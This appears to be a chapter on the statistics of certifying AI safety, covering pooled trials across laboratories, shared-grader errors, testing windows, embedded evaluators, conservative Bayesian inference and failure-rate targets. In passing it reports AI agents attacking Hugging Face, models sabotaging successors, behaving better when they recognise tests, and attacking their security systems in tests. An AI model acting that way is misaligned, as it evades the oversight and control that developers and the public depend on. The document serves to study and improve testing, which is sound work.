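A safety decision sometimes needs the highest result rather than the average. Suppose five laboratories each measure the percentage of dangerous requests they can get a model to answer, and their results average 50%, with a high of 55%. The 55% may come from the team with the best method. An attacker would copy that method, so the average would understate the danger. The highest result is also partly due to luck, so the team that got it should repeat its method on new requests before anyone relies on the figure.

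### Adding up clean results

The filter with the 1-in-1,000 limit needs 2,995 clean trials to pass. Suppose five laboratories run 600 trials each and none sees a failure. Each result is weak on its own, because a filter exactly at the limit would complete 600 trials without a failure 55 percent of the time. It would complete all 3,000 without a failure only 5 percent of the time, so the combined results are enough for the filter to pass.

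This works only if the 3,000 trials are all different cases. Laboratories that download their requests from the same public list are repeating each other's work. The table assumes that the filter always treats the same request the same way.

| What the five laboratories tested | Trials that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 new requests each | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 400 new requests each, plus the same 200 from a public list | 2,200 | 0.14% |
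| 600 new requests each, but two laboratories had an older version of the filter | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| The same 600 requests | 600 | 0.50% |

Requests that are not identical can still be too similar to count as independent trials. The correction for dependence between trials then applies across laboratories as well as within them.

The test conditions also have to match the claim. If five laboratories each run 600 trials in a different language and see no failures, the combined 3,000 trials put the average failure rate across the five languages below 0.1 percent. But the rate in any single language could still be as high as 0.5 percent, because only 600 trials were in that language.

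Withheld failures do the most damage. Suppose ten laboratories test a filter that sits exactly at the limit, and those that see a failure don't report it. There is a 74 percent chance that at least five will have clean results to publish, but a reader who combines five of those results will think that the risk of false certification is 5 percent. Registering every laboratory's test before it starts and counting all the tests afterwards, including any that go unreported, protects against this. With a full count, a failure doesn't have to end the test, because the pooled trials can follow a plan that allows for some failures.

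Pooling also makes a clean result less dependent on one laboratory's set-up. Suppose the limit applies to the average failure rate across many possible set-ups, and the rate varies between them according to an exponential distribution, so that its standard deviation equals its average. A filter exactly at the limit then has a 25 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials at one laboratory, because that laboratory's set-up may happen to trigger few failures. If five laboratories run 600 trials each, the chance that none of them sees a failure is 9.5 percent. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would take 821 trials at each of the five laboratories, or 4,105 in total, compared with 19,000 at a single laboratory.

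### When every laboratory makes the same mistake

The formula for the standard error applies only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If they all use the same AI grader, its errors appear in every result and don't average out. Suppose the grader adds an error of about 2 points to each laboratory's pass rate, on top of the variation in the first table. The true standard error for five laboratories rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points, and it would stay above 2 even with a thousand laboratories. Comparing results would not reveal the problem, because a shared error doesn't make them differ.

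Shared prompts cause the same problem. If no public list contains requests in an obscure cipher, five laboratories working from those lists will all miss a filter's failure to block such requests. Using evaluators with similar backgrounds may cause it too. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted laws on independent checks of AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. Evaluators who trained together and read the same papers are likely to think of similar attacks.

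Laboratories need a common protocol to find out whether they get the same answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they share more of their methods. A sensible compromise is for every laboratory to run a common core of trials and use its remaining time for trials with requests and graders of its own choosing.

ISO 5725 defines *trueness* as how close the average result is to an accepted reference value, as opposed to how closely the results agree with each other. AI safety tests seldom have a reference value, but testers can make one. A developer could give every laboratory a second filter, altered to let through 1 in 100 of their requests, without saying which filter is which. A laboratory that runs 600 trials on the altered filter should see about six failures. If its test works properly, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 400, so a laboratory that sees none probably has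 a problem with its grader or set-up.

### Joint exercises between governments

The network of government AI institutes now called NAAIMES ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led an exercise that compared methods for testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, multilingual ability and *closed-domain hallucination*, in which a model adds claims that are missing from the text it is working from. The institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results, and so could the optimisation techniques used to run the model.

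Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 translated prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. People and an AI grader judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability varied from case to case. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture, more thorough testing of the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for human judges.

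In this exercise, the organisations divided the work and compared the results across languages. Pooling the prompts into one sample of 6,000 would have been a mistake, because a translated request is close to a paraphrase of the original. Also, if one laboratory judges all the Kiswahili answers and another judges all the Korean ones, a gap between the two scores may come from the model or from the judges. Having every laboratory also judge some answers in a common language would help to separate these causes.

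The July 2025 exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. They mainly aimed to understand the problems of running such tests rather than to measure the models, so this was again a comparison of methods. None of the three exercises was a pooled test of whether a system meets a safety criterion, and they are better evidence of how hard such a test would be to organise.

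### Two companies test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic ran its own alignment tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could test the models rather than the safeguards.

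OpenAI and Anthropic found differences between the models that matter to users. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 to help with simulated misuse. A rival has less reason than the developer to overlook such problems, and may run tests the developer hasn't thought of.

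The companies did not pool any data, and the exercise could not measure the variation between them because they did not both run the same test on the same model. Comparing their scores directly would also be unfair, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The exchange is best understood as a swap of methods, in which each company lent the other its tests for a few weeks.

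### How long outside testers get

Sharing testing between laboratories allows more trials, but not longer ones. If five teams each have ten days, none of them can observe what an agent does in its third week.

In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a *Financial Times* report that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved in the tests described them as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI had also promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on specialised data) to see how a determined user could misuse them, but according to the report it had done so only with older, less capable models.

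OpenAI replied that automated testing had made its work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps when the problem is the number of trials, but it helps much less when people need to think of new attacks or an agent needs to run for a long time.

Another complaint was that OpenAI tested *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but it is hard to establish for rare failures, because comparing the failure rates of two versions takes many trials. A small test of the final version would easily miss a doubling of its failure rate.

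The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests a longer testing window. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the July 2025 text considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, the same figure as in AEF-1. This is guidance on what is usually enough, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the code.

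Outside evaluators seem to get little time to test most models. In the best-documented recent case, METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before release. It spent about three of those weeks on active evaluation and shared preliminary results on August 1. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, which got four days with Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment.

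Shortening a test window reduces the time left for testing disproportionately, because some of the work takes the same time however long the window is. Suppose a team needs three days to get access, connect its software and fix the first round of errors. It then has 17 days left for testing in a 20-day window, but only one in a four-day window. One day leaves no time to repeat a run after finding a mistake or to carry out a 100-hour trial.

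### A minimum wait before internal use

Even testing 20 days before a public release may be too late, because a company can use a model internally for months before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before its release. METR therefore wants earlier tests for dangerous capabilities and better forecasts of them before training begins.

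Two proposals in November 2026 would have made companies wait before using a new model themselves. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggested a legal rule under which a developer would file a checkpoint's *hash*, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents, take longer to appear.

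The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang rejected a ban on training the next checkpoint partly because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

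If every laboratory reports a hash of the model it tested, readers can check whether the pooled results all come from the same version and whether the company went on to use that version.

At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which included speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days as an experiment. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

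The wait Anthropic has committed to rules out only research to improve the capabilities of future models (Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full). The other proposal would block every internal use except safety testing. Neither wait would do much to prevent theft, since the weights exist throughout.

Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, half of what the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Sixty days contain about 43 working days. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for slowing the race to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the delays from both waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial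 superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

That finding is more encouraging for testing than the paper's conclusion suggests. If a 60-day wait slows developers so little, it could give testers about two months with each model without much lost progress. However, the figures come from a forecasting model, and nobody has yet observed how such a wait affects a company's research.

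A 60-day wait doesn't guarantee any testing, because a company could leave the model untouched for that time and then use it. annawang mentions an alternative in which the wait lasts until the developer has met some condition. The condition could be a stated number of trials or a set of runs as long as the intended use. This would tie the delay to evidence, but it would also give developers a reason to choose easy trials.

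People also disagree about when the wait should begin. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that it should begin only when the model is public. Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust the model with the public shouldn't trust it with that research. Public use would also show how the model handles far more kinds of request than testers can write, though any failures would affect users. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns against delaying a release for safety tests unless the company also delays development and internal use.

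### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor before any outside tester sees either model.

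Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, gives two more reasons. First, many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider with access only to the model can't test those procedures. Second, models may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need to look inside the model to deal with this.

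Embedded evaluators could also study long trials without having to wait for them. A company's staff may run a new agent for thousands of hours before release, and evaluators could draw a random sample from the records of that work, which show the agent doing real tasks with real tools. The sample would cover only internal use, which may differ from how customers use the agent.

Apollo says it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument about the timing of tests is still persuasive, but its case for employee-equivalent access is less certain, because a company might be able to provide the necessary records and earlier checkpoints without giving an outsider everything an employee can see.

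Outside evaluators can also use what they learn at one company when they assess the next. Apollo Research points out that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but that detecting *scheming* (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) takes expertise that building products does not require. One organisation could collect that expertise and use it at several developers. This works only if such assessments become normal, since an arrangement with one willing company would not support the staff. Relying on one organisation would also spread any weakness in its methods to every company it assessed.

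### Secrets, costs and dependence

Companies have been slower to give outsiders "employee-like access" than the phrase suggests. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a December 2026 commentary, calls the promise excellent but says companies have not entirely kept it in practice, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangements are expensive and inconvenient. Longer tests also tie up a company's engineers and may delay its product.

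In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that evaluators also need to protect their secrets, including *held-out* test sets, which developers must not see if the results are to be meaningful. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

Laboratories can pool some kinds of results without disclosing much. For clean results, each laboratory has to report only its number of trials, its number of failures and the version it tested. If the laboratories stop at different times, they can multiply their betting scores instead. With a 90 percent stake, 600 clean trials raise a score from 1 to about 1.72, and five independent scores of 1.72 multiply to about 15. Raising the combined score to 20 would take 327 more clean trials of the filter, from any laboratory. It is harder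 to check for duplicate requests without showing them to anyone. Comparing hashes would reveal exact copies but not paraphrases.

The developer controls access to the model, so it can affect every laboratory's results at once. If it gives five teams the same misconfigured model, they will agree on the wrong answer. It can also decide which teams to invite back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this.

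Money and personal ties can influence evaluators even when nobody applies pressure. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but that METR acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that supplies Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Robin Bloomfield, whose experience includes nuclear safety, thinks some ties are unavoidable because the people with enough expertise will have met during their careers. Having several evaluators with different funders would help, provided they don't all depend on the same company for access.

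The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors bring independence and specialised knowledge, but says they should complement a company's own safety work rather than replace it. This is reasonable with regard to expertise, since employees know the system best. It is less convincing with regard to trust, because an outside test is most useful when readers have reason to doubt the company's own tests.

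A September 2026 article on these arrangements from the think tank Brookings is titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, and a simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose an embedded evaluator can open any of a million records of an agent's work, reads 200 and finds no failures. This result puts the failure rate below 1.5 percent if the evaluator picked the records at random and would have recognised any failure, but it puts no limit on the rate if the company picked them.

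## From test results to a certificate

A *certificate* is a formal statement that a system meets a safety criterion. Regulators, customers and other companies may rely on it without seeing the test, so it has to include the conditions under which the claim holds.

### What a certificate has to include

Suppose the filter lets through one of the 4,742 requests in the test, the most it can let through and still pass. Its certificate might contain the following.

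| Item | Example for the filter |
|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests get through |
| Reference distribution | Requests for dangerous help in chemistry and biology, in English and Spanish, with a stated share in disguise |
| System version | A hash of the filter, the model behind it and the settings of both |
| Confidence | 95 percent, from 4,742 requests and a pass rule fixed in advance |
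| Assumptions | The team drew the requests independently, and the graders recognised every failure |
| Expiry | Any change to the filter or the model, a clear shift in what users send, or six months |

Leaving out one item can make the rest hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted a model to attack the security systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, but the post does not give the number of tests. Zero attempts in 50 tests would put Astra's rate below 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, while zero in 500 would put it below 0.6 percent.

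For an agent, the reference distribution has to include run length. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix and length of runs in real use.

The expiry date is partly a matter of judgement, because no formula predicts when changes outside the system, such as attackers sharing a new method, will make an old test irrelevant.

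### What the 95 percent refers to

The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that a certified system is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress this difference, which can be large, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose companies submit 1,000 filters for the clean test of 2,995 requests. Good filters fail on 1 in 10,000 requests, and bad ones fail at exactly the limiting rate.

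| Filters submitted | Good filters that pass | Bad filters that pass | Share of certified filters that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 good, 100 bad | 667 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 good, 900 bad | 74 | 45 | 38% |

Every certificate in the table is a valid 95 percent certificate. To decide how far to trust one, a regulator also needs an estimate of how many bad filters companies submit, which the test can't provide.

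### Starting from limited beliefs

Bayesian statistics can turn a test result into a probability of safety, but the assessor must first specify a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors have beliefs that detailed, so many choose a mathematically convenient prior, which adds assumptions they didn't intend. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the calculated probability of safety.

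In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, rather than a full prior. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest probability of safety after the test.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to automated cars. They use Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers and suppose a company aims to build cars 100 times safer. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars meet this goal, and assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Zhao and colleagues ask how far the cars must drive without a death before there is a 95 percent probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

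The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent exactly on the goal. Any safer car would be more likely to complete the test, so the result would count for more. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human death rate, because cars only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to rule out. Nothing goes in between, since cars in that range would also be safe enough. After n miles without a death,

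probability of meeting the limit = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence, ε is the death rate per mile that the company is aiming for, and p is the limit. After 69 million miles, a car at the limit has a 47 percent chance of having caused no deaths, and a car at the goal has a 99 percent chance. If there were no deaths, the odds in favour of safety rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95 percent.

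The table shows how the requirement changes with the assessor's prior confidence. The last column applies the same formula to the filter, with a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death | Clean requests for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,270 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5,710 |
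| Ordinary test at 95% confidence | 275 million | 2,995 |

The saving in the first row comes entirely from the assessor's 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify with conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They would also look at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. An AI filter is a learned model, and such filters have a short history, so an assessor would struggle to justify 90 percent confidence. At 50 percent, the method requires about as much testing as the ordinary calculation.

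The stated beliefs also limit what the assessor can claim. No amount of driving without a death supports a claim that the death rate is lower than the company's goal, because those beliefs give no reason to expect a lower rate.

A failure increases the amount of testing required much more under this method than under the ordinary test. With 90 percent prior confidence, one failure raises the filter's requirement from 830 requests to about 7,660, if the assessor assumes that no filter can fail less often than once in a million requests. The ordinary test requires only 4,742 requests after one failure. After a failure, the least favourable prior places the 90 percent at the one-in-a-million failure rate. A failure is very unlikely at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence that the filter belongs to the other 10 percent.

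When a test has failures, the result depends on the assumed minimum failure rate, or floor, which is hard to justify precisely. In one of the paper's examples, cars that have caused 43 deaths must drive 79 billion miles to support a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the same formula would give about 45 billion miles. The method is most useful for tests with no failures, where the floor doesn't matter.

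Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior depends on the quantity being estimated. An assessor estimating the expected death rate needs a different prior from the one used for the probability of meeting a limit. Reusing that prior would give a result that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

### Carrying a record over to a changed system

Restarting the count of clean requests after every patch is safe but wasteful if the patch changes very little. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record an assessor can still count. Version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass in the example above. The company then updates the software to version B, and the assessor states how confident they are that B is no worse than A. The last column gives the corresponding figures for a filter whose old version had handled 830 clean requests.

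| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean requests for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2,190 |

A doubt of only 1 percent requires more than a quarter of the original testing. At 80 percent, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. This seems absurd, but it happens because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that version A met the company's goal, and has only the weaker belief that version B is probably no worse than A. If the 90 percent confidence still applies directly to B, the assessor would do better to use it.

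A longer clean record for A can even make B harder to certify. The least favourable prior includes a case in which A is nearly perfect but the update has made B slightly too dangerous to meet the limit. A's clean miles fit that case as well as the case in which both versions are good, so only testing B can distinguish the two cases.

The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged system to a new environment. For example, a car tested in one city may face different weather and traffic in another, and a filter tested on chemistry students' questions may later receive questions from organised criminals.

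Companies may also point to an improving trend across versions. Car makers report how often a human driver has to take over, and that rate has fallen as the technology has matured. Zhao and colleagues argue against judging a car's safety by this trend. Drivers may take over less often because they trust the car and have stopped watching closely. The latest update, which is the version that needs the certificate, can also make the car less safe while the average trend continues downwards, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure.

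### Ten properties in one certificate

A certificate usually covers several properties. If the team issues it only when the model passes every test, the risks of false certification don't add up, as with the ten kinds of harmful request. With ten independent tests at 95 percent confidence, a model that is unsafe in one respect has at most a 5 percent chance of getting the certificate, and one that is unsafe in two has at most a 0.25 percent chance.

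Power falls quickly, however, when a model must pass every test. A safe model with an 80 percent chance of passing each test passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. To give it an 80 percent chance overall, each test needs a power of about 98 percent. If the ten tests are clean tests of 2,995 requests, a filter has that chance of passing each one only if it fails on fewer than about 1 in 134,000 requests in every category.

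Larger tests that allow a few failures help more than relaxing the confidence level. If each category's test uses 7,752 requests and allows up to three failures, a filter that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests passes all ten tests about 92 percent of the time. The ten tests require 77,520 requests in total.

A regulator can instead set one limit on the total risk and divide it among the properties, which *Bounding the Black Box* calls *risk budgeting*. Each kind of failure gets its own limit, weighted by how often the conditions for it occur, and the weighted limits add up to no more than the overall limit. The chance of false certification does not grow with the number of properties here either. If the total risk is too high, at least one kind of failure must exceed its limit, and the system would have to pass that test by luck. This holds only if the regulator fixes the limits before seeing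 the results. Otherwise, a developer could get extra chances to pass by lowering the limit for a kind of failure that tested well and raising it for one that tested badly.

### Evidence that depends on the same assumption

Certificates often combine several kinds of evidence about the same property, such as results from a fixed set of prompts, an attack campaign and records of internal use. If these are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the case for safety strengthens much faster than it would if they shared an assumption.

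Suppose each method exposes 90 percent of unsafe agents if its grader can recognise the failure, and none if the grader can't. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that a grader can't, and that a safe agent always passes.

| Methods with clean results | Evidence for safety, if each has its own grader | Evidence for safety, if all use the same grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
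| 2 | 48 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 328 to 1 | 19.6 to 1 |

When all the methods share a grader, the evidence can never reach 20 to 1, even with a hundred methods, because there is a 5 percent chance that the grader is blind and none of them could have found anything. Once the evidence is close to that limit, the team should stop adding methods and check the grader. Reducing the chance of a blind grader to 1 percent would raise the limit to 100 to 1.

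One of OpenAI's first outside assessments shows this structure in practice. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

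The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving detectable traces, that ability could explain both clean test results and clean records of internal use. Assessing detectability separately is a good design because a weakness there would show how much to discount the other claims.

### A certificate in two stages

*Bounding the Black Box*, by two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes how a regulator might certify systems whose internals it can't inspect. In the first stage, a public authority chooses the acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the range of conditions to which it applies, ε (epsilon, which here doesn't refer to the car company's goal). *Bounding the Black Box* treats this choice as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and argues that the developer should not make it. In the second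 stage, the developer tests whether the system's failure rate stays below δ within ε.

The paper illustrates the second stage with a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians:

1. The tester draws a random sample of images in which the system correctly sees a pedestrian.
2. For each image, the tester makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches on the lens or random noise.
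3. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system was in its most favoured wrong answer.
4. If these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses that curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. The tester averages the results over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is at most δ.

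The certificate guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that the failure rate under the stated conditions is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test against the same δ and ε, and a materially updated system must be retested. These are advantages over paperwork that only describes how a company manages risk. The paper uses the braking system only as an illustration and does not certify a real product.

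The paper excludes deliberate attacks, fairness, explainability and any input outside ε. Excluding attacks is reasonable for headlights and dirty lenses, but it means the method doesn't cover the filter, which is meant to withstand people trying to get past it. In the list's first step, the tester starts from images that the system already gets right, so the calculation also leaves out any pedestrian the system misses in perfect conditions.

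The limit in the example is one failure per billion hours, but the test measures failures per image. If a camera took 30 images a second and each image were an independent chance to fail, one failure per billion images would mean about one failure every 9,000 hours.

Hoeffding's inequality would make such a limit almost impossible to verify. To be confident at level 1 − α that an average is within a margin t of the truth, it requires

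n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the margin cannot exceed the limit. For a limit of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the exact binomial formula requires 4.6 billion. For the filter, Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million requests instead of 2,995. The paper rightly says that calculating n in advance helps with planning, but it does not give the result for its own example.

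Fitting a curve can reduce the sampling noise, but the result then depends on the curve being accurate in its far tail. In a check on altered text, the method estimated that a model would stay correct 94.44 percent of the time, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is impressive accuracy for ordinary purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

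When testers introduce random typing errors into a language model's input, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution even after the transformation, so the method can't give a certificate. The paper suggests testing under other conditions where the scores do follow one, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The resulting certificate would be valid for word replacements, but not for the typing errors users make.

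### Failure-rate targets in industry and aviation

Other industries use numerical targets. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four *safety integrity levels*. For equipment that works continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table lists these limits along with the target for catastrophic failures in aviation. It also shows how long one copy would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each rate at 95 percent confidence, if the hazard is constant.

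| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | Below 1 in 1 billion | 340,000 years |

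A filter that receives 1,000 harmful requests an hour and lets through 1 in 1,000 fails about once an hour. The 1-in-1,000 limit is modest by aviation standards, but that doesn't make it wrong, because most of those failures would do far less damage than an aircraft crash.

Nobody reaches the lower rows of the table by testing alone. Engineers choose the integrity level before they design the system, because the level determines what evidence they will need. Aircraft makers follow DO-178, a standard that requires a traceable record from each requirement to the code that implements it, along with reviews and structured tests. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure of software certified this way. Its source for that dates from 2011, and the claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and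 2019, the software correctly implemented a dangerous specification.

Engineers can trace requirements through ordinary code because they wrote it and can read it. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no reviewer can identify which ones implement a safety requirement. AI developers therefore lack most of the design evidence that lets the aviation industry claim failure rates far lower than testing could demonstrate. Past operation can fill part of the gap, and IEC 61508 accepts arguments that a system is *proven in use*. But those arguments weaken whenever the system changes, and AI companies change their models often.

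### When tests cannot settle the matter

Sometimes a company has to act before the evidence can support a claim in either direction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with *High* capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

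On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

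The "cannot rule out" standard applies the same burden of proof as the filter test, and in this case the presumption of danger was right. By September 1, OpenAI had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer, and it classified the model as Critical. Waiting for that evidence before tightening security would have left a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But one case does not show how often the presumption is wrong.

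OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the precautions as a response to both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to safer environments, and monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

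The restrictions also affected users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. If the restrictions keep defenders from finding flaws that attackers will find anyway, failing a safe system or blocking a safe use of one makes people less secure.

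If overlooking a dangerous capability is 100 times as bad as taking needless precautions, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of the capability is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. That favours caution in a case like Astra's, where preliminary results already pointed to danger. But a company that has run no tests can't rule out anything either, and "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2 percent or 60 percent. A company that uses the phrase should therefore publish a rough probability and the evidence that would change its mind.

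Temporary, narrow precautions are also easier to justify than broad ones. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses more tightly than its ordinary ones and kept testing. A refusal to certify does much more harm if no practical test could ever reverse it.

### Arguments for safety as well as tests

A safety case is meant to supply the argument for why a test should predict real use, which a certificate based on one test can't provide. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to industries where failures can kill. The filter's safety case would include its test result, the reasons to think the test requests resemble real ones, the evidence about the grader, and the plan for new kinds of attack.

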